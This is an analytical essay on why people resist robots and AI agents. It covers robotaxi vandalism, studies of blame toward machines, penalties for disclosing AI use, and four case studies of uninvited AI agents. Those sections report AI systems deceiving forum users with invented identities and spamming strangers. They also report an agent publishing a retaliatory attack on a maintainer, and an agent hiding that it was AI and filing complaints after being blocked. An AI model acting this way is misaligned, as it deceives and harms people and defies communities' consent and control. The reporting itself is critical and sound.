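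In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel announced a "Week of Cone", a protest against robotaxis timed to coincide with a state hearing on expanding the services. It told people to make sure that a car was empty before putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Taylor reported the group's complaints that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added traffic and recorded people, and that the city's residents had not consented. This was the best-explained sabotage of any robotaxi, and the published reasons were mainly about the cars' conduct and residents' consent and did not include jobs.

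The attacks on Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025 are harder to interpret. During protests against immigration raids, people damaged at least six of the cars and set some on fire. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, says it is unclear whether protesters singled out the cars, since they also damaged rental scooters. An empty car is an easy target in a riot because nobody is inside to defend it or get hurt.

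Other attackers have put passengers at risk. Mathews recalls a man with a hatchet who chased Cruise's robotaxis around San Francisco, sometimes with people inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another attack that left a passenger helpless in a Waymo. A human driver might have tried to get away, but a car that always stops for people in front of it is easier to attack, because its good behaviour towards pedestrians lets an attacker hold it in place.

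Some of the abuse in Philadelphia looks like play. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that someone kicked over a delivery robot around midnight on a Saturday, 18 days after the service began. Another pedestrian sat on one during a delivery. Neither seems to have made any demand, though one passer-by called the machines "police surveillance bots". The city already had a reputation for abusing robots. In 2015 someone decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands with strangers' help. It threatened nobody's job and could travel only when people agreed to take it.

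Research supports the idea that people may attack a robot for fun. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had obstructed and mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Many said they did it because they were curious how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it. Most saw the robot as more like a person than a machine, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. If this also applies to adults, the blinking eyes on Philadelphia's robots could attract abuse as well as affection.

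In a related 2015 study, Dražen Brščić and colleagues programmed a robot to predict when children were likely to abuse it and to escape before they started. This reduced the abuse, although the robot did nothing to change the children's opinion of it. Both studies offer little evidence about adults who attack machines with weapons.

### Why vandalism is a poor guide to opinion

People have reported about 30 eggings of Waymo's cars in Denver since the service launched there in September 2026. Police suspect one man, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Incident counts can therefore overstate how many people oppose the cars, just as one person can file most of the noise complaints in a city.

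A rising count of attacks may also reflect a bigger fleet, and it leaves out everyone who encountered the cars and did nothing to them. More than 80,000 people were on Waymo's waiting list in San Francisco during the summer when protesters put traffic cones on driverless cars. Commentators can read almost any motive into the attacks that remain unexplained. A KQED podcast traced Waymo vandalism to a collective anxiety about AI. That is possible, but people throwing eggs at the cars doesn't confirm it.

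### Sharing the gains

If unequal gains cause the opposition, companies should be able to reduce it by sharing them. Cruise told Taylor in 2023 that it gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered over two million meals to San Franciscans short of food. Two months later, about half of the city's voters still opposed driverless passenger services. The programme did nothing for drivers who had lost fares, but it may have won over some of the people who received rides or meals. Nobody appears to have compared them with people who didn't.

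Payments to the people who lose work might be a better remedy, and Massachusetts tried this with ride-hailing. In 2016 the state imposed a 20-cent fee on each Uber or Lyft ride and set aside five cents to help the taxi industry. Reuters reported that some taxi owners still wanted the state to ban the ride services unless they met the same requirements as taxis. Five cents a ride was very little compensation for a lost fare, so the owners' response doesn't show that a larger payment would fail.

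The Minneapolis proposal would share work instead of money. A driver who lost passengers to Waymo could work as a monitor in one of its cars, but the monitor's wage would remove much of the saving that makes a robotaxi worth running. No robotaxi or delivery-robot company seems to have published data on how opinion changed after it shared its gains with bystanders or displaced workers. A city could collect such data by charging a fee per driverless trip, paying the money to drivers who had lost income, and polling them and other residents before and after the first payments.

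## Are machines judged more harshly than people for the same breach

A courier who leaves a bicycle across a kerb ramp breaks the same rule as a delivery robot that stops there. If people judge the robot more harshly, a company whose robots behave as well as human couriers could still face opposition. Psychologists test for this double standard by describing the same act to all participants and randomly varying whether a person or a machine did it.

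Experiments comparing reactions to machines and people have conflicting results, partly because they measure different judgements. Participants often feel less outrage when a machine does wrong than when a person does, but they generalise more from the machine's failures. How much they blame the machine depends heavily on what it did and whether a human could have prevented the harm.

### Outrage at the act and at the company

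In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Some read that a personnel specialist had rated women's applications lower, and others read that an algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

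The researchers added more people after the first 240 gave no clear result, a practice that can make a chance finding look real. But the gap appeared again in five more experiments, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, where it was 0.26.

Participants were more lenient towards the algorithm because they thought it less prejudiced. Once the researchers took this into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. People may therefore be less lenient towards machines when motive hardly matters, such as when a robot blocks a kerb ramp and strands a wheelchair user.

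People were also somewhat more lenient towards a company when its algorithm discriminated than when its personnel specialist did. In one experiment, 211 people judged the company slightly less negatively (54 against 60 out of 100), and in another, people were less likely to find it legally liable. But people were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm even before they learned of any discrimination, much as some residents object to a robot before it has done anything wrong. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company before and after they learned that it had discriminated. Beforehand, outrage averaged 24 if the company screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 if it used a person. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. The discrimination had therefore added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible.

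Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies, 1,252 participants thought sexism had motivated an algorithm more than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups can't explain the conflict. The safest reading is that people sometimes excuse a machine because it has no motives, but deployers can't count on this.

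### Blame depends on the act and on who else was there

People sometimes apply different rules to machines. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz ran three studies of a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices a fifth. Participants blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. They blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing, but judged a humanoid robot more like a human.

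People also care whether the victims a robot saves are innocent, not just how many it saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, used an accident in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident.

Awad and Levine (2020) used a more realistic scenario, crashes involving cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both failed to prevent the death, participants blamed the human more. The size of this gap varied widely across five experiments.

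| People | What they read | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | A short description of the crash | 16.9 |
| 382 | A short description of the crash | 17.5 |
| 389 | A dilemma in which the car kills five people instead of one | 3.6 |
| 375 | A mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, a national sample | A mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The last two experiments used similar articles, but the gap was about four times as large in the smaller sample, so people in the country as a whole may divide the blame almost evenly.

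A machine still seems to get less blame when a human is involved. In the first experiment, the machine's average blame was 68 when machines filled both roles and 57 when a human was the backup driver, although the machine made the same mistake in both cases. A Dutch study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people put most of the blame on the driver, although they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A remote worker who supervises delivery robots could be blamed in the same way.

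The evidence is mixed when no human shares control. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes one experiment in which 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. In another, 513 people read about a risky decision that caused harm, and blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, concludes from similarly conflicting findings that whether machines are blamed more or less depends on the comparison.

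When an AI agent causes harm, people may divide the blame between the agent and its user. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal, but the AI chose a harmful way to reach it and lost people money. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated its ability to foresee the result at 68 on average, compared with 38 for the user. Participants didn't judge a human assistant who had done the same thing, so this isn't evidence of a double standard. The story also had no deployer for them to blame.

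Following an AI's advice doesn't seem to excuse selfish behavior much, and may excuse it less than following a human's advice does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could use points worth real money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished people who had followed an AI's advice as much as people who had followed a human's, but held those who had followed a human's advice less responsible.

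### One machine's failure counts against the others

When one machine fails, a community deciding whether to admit a fleet has to predict what the others will do, as well as assign blame for the failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on such predictions, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, either by an algorithm or by a person. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

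The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. Across the experiments, the gap ranged from about 0.34 to 0.65 standard deviations. People who worked or had trained in technology generalised in the same way, and so did people who scored well on a test about algorithms.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. In a later experiment, they told some participants that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. The gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

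Generalisation also affected willingness to use a service. Parents and expectant parents who read about an algorithm's errors were 0.55 standard deviations less inclined to apply for family benefits than those who read about a person's errors. For disability benefits, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations.

Manoli and colleagues found that people generalize from one AI's wrongdoing to other AIs, much as they do from an AI's error. Their second experiment told 684 people about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. Ezal either deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely AIs or humans in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

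| Group | After Ezal behaved normally | After Ezal did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

People thought worse of all AIs after one AI misbehaved, but a single human's misconduct had no clear effect on their view of humanity. Even after the misconduct, they expected less immoral behaviour from AIs than from humans. The double standard was in how far their opinions fell, which was further for AIs because AIs had started with a better reputation.

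How much one member's wrongdoing damages the reputation of others also depends on the size of the group. In the researchers' first experiment, 720 participants rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a category. A human assistant's wrongdoing damaged the reputation of other human assistants about as much as a chatbot's damaged that of other chatbots. Similarly, a reckless bicycle courier may well make people think worse of couriers, but not of humans in general.

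People in Longoni and colleagues' experiments were probably wrong to generalise from one state agency to another, because the agencies were unlikely to use similar systems. But it is often reasonable to generalise across a fleet, because machines with the same software can fail in the same way, as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's power cut.

Generalisation therefore makes a large fleet's reputation easy to damage. Suppose each robot has a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an incident that reaches the local news. A single robot would cause one about every eight years. A fleet of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one in any given month, if incidents are independent. If residents count each incident against the whole fleet, its reputation can get worse as it grows, even if no robot drives any worse.

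A careful company may also suffer for a careless rival's failures. It can try to explain how its machines differ, and Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. Most San Franciscans came to support robotaxis after Cruise's disgrace, so they apparently either distinguished between companies or forgave quickly. But when one of a company's own machines fails, it can't argue that the rest of its fleet is different, because the machines are alike.

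### Admitting to AI and being found out

Unlike a delivery robot, which is obviously a machine, an AI agent may produce text that looks like a person's, so someone has to decide whether to label it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied a related choice, whether people should admit to using AI, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned of AI grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

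Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. According to the abstract of the researchers' paper, *The transparency dilemma*, it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still penalised disclosure, but less heavily.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traced the loss of trust to three impressions. People who learned that someone had used AI thought the work was done in a less typical way, the person was less committed to it, and the result was less authentic. They seem to be reacting more to a breach of an unwritten norm than to the quality of the work. If so, the penalty should shrink where using AI becomes normal, though University of Arizona material on the research says it is unclear whether it will.

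Other recent studies also found a penalty. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people thought worse of messages written by an AI, and of those written by a person with an AI's help. For creative writing, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) tested several remedies suggested by earlier research, and the penalty persisted.

These studies mostly concern people who use AI, and their results may not apply to an agent that openly acts under its own name. Glessmer (2025), a blogger on university teaching, reports Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted an autonomous AI more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. Much of the penalty may therefore be for seeming to hand over work that others expected the person to do.

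Trust falls further when someone's AI use is exposed than when they disclose it, but hiding it can still lose less trust on average because it may never be exposed. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by 16 points and exposure lowered it by 24, hiding AI use would lose less whenever the chance of exposure was below two-thirds. Schilke and Reimann suggest that compulsory disclosure can work if an organisation enforces it strictly, which makes exposure more likely.

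The chance of exposure is also higher in online communities that keep a public record of every contribution, because someone may look back years later. If people generalise from one AI to others, exposing a hidden agent can also damage the reputation of openly labelled agents, whose operators had no part in the secret. Whether or not trust suffers, members can't consent to an agent they don't know is there, which was one objection to a secret AI experiment on the discussion site Reddit.

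### What apology, explanation and repair achieve

A mistake doesn't always make people dislike a robot. In a 2017 experiment by Nicole Mirnig and colleagues, 45 people answered a small humanoid robot's questions and followed its instructions to build things with toy bricks. People whose robot made mistakes liked it more than those whose robot made none, and didn't think it was less intelligent. However, the mistakes were harmless, and people can like a robot without trusting it.

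When a mistake does damage trust, the timing of an apology seems to matter. In 2015 Paul Robinette and colleagues had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation. After leading them badly, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave them a reason to trust it. Each of these could restore trust if the robot waited until it next asked people to follow, but not if it responded straight after the mistake.

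Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reported an experiment in which a robot co-worker made repeated errors and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None fully restored its trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well. A company that issues the same apology each time its robot blocks a pavement should therefore expect the apologies to lose their effect.

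Evidence that a machine has improved may persuade people more than words do. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people gave up on an algorithm more readily than on a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake, unless the algorithm could learn. A software update that fixes a fault across a whole fleet is similar evidence that a human workforce can't easily match. Serve and Coco both changed how their robots operated after the bus-shelter crashes in Chicago, but nobody seems to have measured whether residents knew or cared.

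These experiments are also a weak guide to how bystanders would react, because the participants stayed with the robot long enough to hear its apology. A pedestrian knocked over by a robot may never meet it again, and her neighbours may hear about the injury but not the remedy. She may also want the company to pay for her stitches, and an apology from the robot is no substitute for that.

### From the laboratory to neighbours and volunteers

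Most of these findings come from people who read a short story about strangers and recorded their judgments on a slider. Awad and Levine acknowledge that people hear about real crashes along with upsetting details, opinion columns and the views of community leaders. They argue that hypothetical stories are a better guide to how people judge others than to how people would act themselves. This is a reasonable defense of the findings on blame and outrage, but it gives less support to those on whether people would use or tolerate a machine.

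In computer simulations by Robinette's group, one bad mistake made many people stop following a robot. But when the group tried a similar test in 2016 in a real building with artificial smoke, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The penalty for disclosure, by contrast, has appeared among real customers. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to get a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers. When chatbots disclosed what they were at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 per cent, far more than trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's examples. But people lose nothing by hanging up on a sales call, so disclosure may have a smaller effect where they need the service.

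Unlike both groups, neighbours and volunteers meet the same machines repeatedly, compare experiences, and have to deal with the consequences. The maintainer of a software project might have to spend an evening correcting a bad algorithm's work, while someone who only reads about the algorithm does not. The participants most like these volunteers were the technology workers in two of the experiments. Those in Longoni and colleagues' study generalised from one algorithm's failure as readily as anyone else. In Bigman and colleagues' study, 155 Norwegian technology workers felt 0.34 standard deviations less outrage at an algorithm's discrimination than at a person's.

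Effects of this size are too small to explain a ban by themselves. If the gap is 0.35 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person judging a machine would be harsher than one judging a human only about 60 per cent of the time. That difference might tip a close vote, such as Glendale's 3–2 decision to suspend delivery robots, but it couldn't produce the 11–0 vote against Amazon's drone facilities in Portland.

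Researchers could test the double standard by having a courier's trolley and a delivery robot of the same size take turns blocking part of the same wide pavement, leaving enough room for wheelchairs. Interviewers could then ask passers-by how annoyed they were, whom they blamed and whether they would let the company continue.

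## What AI agents did that online communities would not accept

In 2025 and 2026, AI software appeared uninvited in a debating forum, programmers' inboxes, a volunteer software project and Wikipedia. People objected every time, although the software's behavior ranged from elaborate lies to polite thanks. Many people involved published detailed accounts, which help show whether online communities object to what agents do or to their being there without permission.

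### Invented identities on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. The forum does not allow bots or undisclosed AI content. Its moderators call the forum "a decidedly human space" in an announcement that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of comments at more than 1,700. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers tailored the arguments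 by using a second language model to infer each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the moderators say the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and, in late April, informed the forum's 3.8 million members. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and made "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404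 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to oppose publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

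The forum already had the rule it needed, but the university changed its procedure. Its ethics commission promised stricter scrutiny and coordination with communities before future experiments. The moderators had asked for more than that. They wanted researchers to be required to get explicit permission before a study that involves interacting with users.

They would have refused this study, but they had helped with others, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving anyone. They therefore seem to have objected to being manipulated without consent, not to research on AI persuasion itself.

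PC Gamer reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's, so the forum did not reject them for being badly written. The comparison is unfair to honest members, because the software could invent whatever life story suited the argument. People go to the forum to have their minds changed by other people, so fake comments do more damage there when they are persuasive.

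### Thank-you emails that recipients called spam

In AI Village, a non-profit called Sage gives AI agents computers, a group chat and email accounts, and lets the public watch. On 22 December 2025 the project's organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

Most people expect a thank-you note to come from someone who means it, and resent bulk mail, even though no moderator or written rule governs who may thank a stranger by email. The agents sent a lot of it. Two of them sent 35 emails between them on the first day, and by Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). A summary on the same page, which a language model wrote and which may contain mistakes, refers to hundreds of emails and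 mentions one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

On Christmas Day an AI agent sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the steps from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It emailed him about six minutes later, having thanked two other prominent programmers in the previous half hour. Under the theory of contextual integrity, using it this way was a breach even though the address was technically public, because programmers attach their addresses to code to identify who wrote it, not to receive messages from machines.

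The email named its sender as an AI model and ended with a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. He also attacked the AI industry for harming the planet and society, so he was probably angry about more than the email. Among the other recipients, Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov replied that spamming people was not a kindness.

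Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded quickly, telling the agents on 26 December not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Later that day he extended the ban to comments and pull requests on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. He conceded that the organisers should probably have acted sooner. In November the project had reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information, and many went to addresses that didn't exist.

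The deployer made the new rule because the recipients had no way to impose one. The rule was only an instruction, and Willison pointed out that an agent with full use of a computer could open another email account unless it was instructed not to. By April 2026 the organisers had added a tool that let agents request approval for unsolicited outreach, although AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that a bug lost all the first day's requests.

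Other deployers have not followed this example. In May, Willison (2026) criticised a different experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes. In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published mail from a self-declared autonomous agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

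Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Hoodline (2026) reported that in early 2026 the project forbade automated posting of AI output and reserved some easy tasks for human newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, explains the purpose of these tasks in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had found a way to speed up some code, and spent longer describing it for a beginner than making the change himself would have taken.

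On 10 February an agent using the name MJ Rathbun took the task. Its first version replaced a function in all 52 places and failed the project's automatic checks, according to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). A narrower version changed three files and cut one measured time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request within hours because the task was for people.

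The agent then searched his record and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him. The agent published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and linked to it beneath the closed request, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), calls this a "counterattack" and describes research into someone's past contributions as "weaponizable".

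Shambaugh replied on the pull request that whoever deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He wrote that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he would hold off because people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

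For six days, nobody admitted to running the agent. Then an anonymous operator described it as a "social experiment" and published the file that set the agent's personality, which Shambaugh reproduces. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After learning of the backlash, the operator had told the agent only that "you should act more professional". The operator's apology to Shambaugh, quoted by The Decoder, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

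Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now prohibits bots and agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or posting comments. People may still use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate a comment, and the pull request form asks contributors to disclose their use of AI. By 23 February, developers of the operating system NuttX were voting on whether to adopt matplotlib's policy.

The maintainers eventually decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. They would also have rejected it if a person had submitted it, but a beginner would have learned from that answer and might have contributed again.

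### Tom's articles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia let anyone edit, but it barred people from using AI to write new articles from scratch and required approval for automated accounts. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* judges that one of the new articles, about a betting project called Long Bets, was good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's.

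Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent disclosed that it was an AI only after that, on a user page where it also accepted responsibility for checking its sources. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the AI model the agent ran on, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account soon after.

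Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered there at length, naming a person as its operator without being asked. An editor posted the string again, but it no longer worked. The agent filed a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots. Wikipedia's editors then removed its access to the talk page too. It kept writing on a blog, where it listed three articles it had written and said its edits cited verifiable sources, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

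The operator seems to have responded by changing the software instead of talking to the editors. One editor found signs in the agent's public code that someone had altered it between the two uses of the string. The Wikipedian contacted a person believed to be the operator but had received no reply when it published its account.

Wikipedia's editors had been discussing agents since mid-February, before Tom appeared, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and hidden behind other people's internet connections. They adopted a new policy on AI that year. Two people voted against it, and reports differ over whether 40 or 44 voted in favour.

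### Which features recur

| | r/changemyview | AI Village | matplotlib | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed as AI | Only after the experiment | Yes | Yes | Only after editors flagged it |
| Invited | No | No | No, the task was for human newcomers | No |
| Volume | Over 1,700 comments in about four months | 157 counted acts by Christmas Day | One pull request and an attack | Several new articles, plus edits |
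| Quality | Persuasive, with invented life stories | Polite, but impersonal | Faster code, but fragile | Passable at a glance |
| Operator reachable | Through an anonymous address, once the experiment was over | Yes | Not for six days, and then anonymously | Not as far as is known |
| Conduct after refusal | Researchers defended the experiment | Agents stopped when told to | Attacked the maintainer, later apologised | Complained about the editors |

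The only thing all four cases have in common is that nobody invited the AI. Secrecy wasn't common to all of them, since Pike's email came from a declared AI. Volume wasn't either, because the matplotlib maintainers turned away a single pull request, while r/changemyview's members lived with well over a thousand fake comments until the researchers confessed. Poor work doesn't explain the pattern, because Shambaugh closed the pull request without a technical review and his colleagues found the weakness in the idea afterwards.

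This favours the consent explanation, but four notorious cases can't establish it. If an agent had arrived uninvited and done something people liked, it would have caused no scandal, and probably nobody would have written about it. A fair test would need to include such agents, as well as agents that asked permission first. The closest example here is the r/changemyview moderators' willingness to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

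Wikipedia and matplotlib do hold agents to a stricter standard than people, who can edit an article or send a pull request without an invitation. Their reasons have little to do with prejudice. Reviewing takes volunteers' time, and a human newcomer they help may one day review other people's work. The Wikipedian's account suggests that readers and editors also value Wikipedia as a record made by people.

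Stricter entry rules for AI agents don't always mean harsher punishment. Shambaugh held off banning the agent for an attack that would normally have got a human contributor banned at once. A person who pretended to be a rape victim on r/changemyview would also have broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

An agent's bad conduct mainly affects what happens after a community refuses it. Matplotlib's maintainers would have closed the pull request and forgotten about it if the agent had moved on to another project. Tom kept access to its talk page until it filed a complaint against an editor. AI Village's organisers changed their instructions within about a day, and the project was still running the following April. No moderator had the power to shut it down, however, so it may not have survived because the organisers listened.

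Willison recommends that a human review anything an agent sends to strangers, which would probably have spared Pike and Shambaugh. But a reviewer who works for the deployer can only catch mistakes, not consent on the community's behalf. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment to make sure that it wasn't harmful, and still approved the AI posing as a rape victim.

The agents also took up the time of moderators, maintainers and recipients, while most of the benefit went to the people running them. AI Village and the Zurich team were doing research, and MJ Rathbun's operator was satisfying a curiosity. Tom's articles might have helped readers, but volunteers would have had to check them.

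### The defence of the agents and their operators

The Zurich researchers made a serious argument that anyone who wants to manipulate a forum can already deploy software like theirs without telling the moderators, and that a community can't prepare without knowing how persuasive such software is. Telling members which comments were fake would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have asked the moderators, or asked members in general terms whether they would accept some deception for research. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested this, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok's view that a society can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. If most members would have said no, as the commenter suspected, that was a reason to ask them.

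Binksmith's defence is that nobody can find out how well agents perform real tasks unless the agents deal with the real world. He thought the emails had wasted little time. That is true for one recipient, who can delete an email in a few seconds. But the argument is weaker when thousands of operators can each make it, and it doesn't address Pike's complaint, which wasn't about time. According to Gizmodo, Binksmith still maintained that it was worthwhile to watch how agents pursue open-ended goals. AI Village does at least publish its logs, so outsiders could establish within a day what had happened.

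The AI agent MJ Rathbun argued that code should be judged without regard to its author, an ideal many programmers share. Open-source projects accept work from people who never reveal their names, and a function's speed does not depend on who wrote it. But Shambaugh was also running a kind of apprenticeship at matplotlib and had set this task for that purpose, which the agent could have learned from the project's guidelines. His refusal would be hard to justify if the project existed only to produce the best code. The agent also attacked Shambaugh personally, which even a good argument for accepting its code would not have excused.

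Tom, an AI agent blocked by Wikipedia, has the best claim to having been treated unfairly. It told editors what it was when they asked, and later conceded on its blog that the block was fair. One editor responded to its explanation by trying to disable it. Because Tom disclosed only after being caught, nobody knows how editors would have treated an agent that identified itself first and sought approval. If Wikipedia blocks agents that admit what they are and misses those that don't, operators will learn not to disclose. They already have a reason to hide their use of AI, since people tend to trust work less when its author admits to using it.

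Editors nevertheless had good reason not to make an exception. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, an educational charity, bars contributions by agents because they act without human approval and pose a security risk. One AI Village agent had emailed the charity to thank it, but nothing suggests that the email prompted the policy. The same concern about agents applied to Tom, whose promise to take responsibility for its sources meant little when no identifiable person was answerable for Tom.

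### How far people steered the agents

On r/changemyview, the researchers made the important decisions. They chose the forum, supplied the models with personal details and approved each comment, so the software was not an AI agent in the strict sense. Describing the episode as a failure of the bots would understate the researchers' responsibility.

AI Village's organisers asked the agents for as many acts of kindness as possible and required confirmation from each recipient. To raise its count, an agent had to contact people who could reply. The organisers didn't choose Pike or write to him, but the emails were a foreseeable result of that goal, particularly after the ones sent in November.

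Much less is known about Tom. Some editors suspected that Tom was a person pretending to be an AI, and one said it made no difference to how they should respond. If the operator did change the code after the first use of the string, someone was paying attention while the agent argued with editors, but that doesn't show who decided to file the complaint.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent MJ Rathbun wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence for autonomy includes the account's GitHub record, which shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The account published the attack eight hours into that period. No person keeps up such a schedule, but someone could have instructed the agent with a single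 message at any point.

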